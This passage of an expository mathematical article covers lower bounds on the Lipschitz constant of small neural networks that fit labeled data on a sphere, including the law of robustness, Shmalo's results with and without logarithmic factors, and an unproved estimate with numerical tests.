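| 3 | d^(1/4) n^(1/2)/log(nd)^(1/4) | d ≥ C log(nd) | 2,600 | 577 |

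With four or more neurons, the bound reaches √(n/k) only if d is at least n^((k−3)/(k−1)), up to logarithmic factors. This threshold is n^(1/3) for four neurons and √n for five.

All these results require more data points than the network has weights and biases, so ReLU networks of these widths could not fit the data. But a single neuron can fit any labels if we can design its activation. We choose a direction u in which all the numbers u·x_i differ and draw a zigzag ψ through the points (u·x_i, y_i). The table shows that the sphere constant must then be at least of order n/√log(nd), far above √n.

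When d exceeds about n/(k log(nd)), there are too many projections for this method. Shmalo describes that range as open for general activations with two or more neurons. For exact fits, however, the averaging argument of Bubeck and colleagues covers much of it, because using the point y′ carries that argument over from the ball to the sphere. For every projection onto k + 1 dimensions, the average squared distance between the projections of points paired by opposite labels is at most of order k(1/n + 1/d). If k is a small fraction of both n and d, L is therefore at least of order √(n/k) or √(d/k), whichever is smaller. When d ≥ n, this proves the conjectured lower bound for exact fits with any Lipschitz activation and no logarithm. (For widths close to n or above, √(n/k) is at most a constant, and any two opposite labels already force L ≥ 1.)

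### What remains unproved

The logarithm matters most when the width is close to the number of data points. Ignoring constants, for n = 10,000 and d = 100, the theorem's bound drops below 1 at about 500 neurons, where √(n/k) is still 4.5. Between 500 and 10,000 neurons, the theorem's bound is therefore weaker than the trivial bound L ≥ 1.

Shmalo replaces log(knd) with log(kd) when n is at least of order kd² log(kd). The proof separates the constant and linear parts of the function from the rest, whose root-mean-square size on the sphere is at most L/√(2d), and adjusts the counting to that size. But the condition limits the width k to less than about n/d², and a ReLU network needs about n/d neurons to fit the data, so the improvement applies only to networks too narrow to fit it.

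For widths between n divided by a power of log n and n/4, Shmalo shows that the bound without a logarithm would follow from one unproved estimate about coin-flip labels in dimensions above a power of log n. The estimate applies to networks with sphere constant at most cε√(n/k), after removing the neurons with high thresholds, which are active only in small caps, and clipping the output to lie between −1 and 1. It states that the sum of all y_i f(x_i) for the resulting function f is at most εn/4 on average over the labels, even when the network is chosen to maximize the sum for each set of labels. A whole network that fits the data has a sum of at least εn/2.

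Shmalo searched numerically for counterexamples to the estimate, using clusters of aligned neurons, stacked caps and other arrangements. None of them exceeded εn/160, a fortieth of the amount the estimate allows. These tests support the estimate, but an untested arrangement could still violate it. The reduction works for every Lipschitz activation, so a proof of the estimate would establish the conjectured lower bound for smooth activations in the same range of widths and dimensions.

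*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, from November 2026, still cites the bound with its logarithm and only for piecewise-linear activations. The largest gap is for smooth activations in moderate dimension. For 400 softplus neurons with unlimited weights and 10,000 data points in 100 dimensions, √(n/k) is 5, but none of these arguments gives a lower bound better than 2, which follows from the closest pair of data points with opposite labels.
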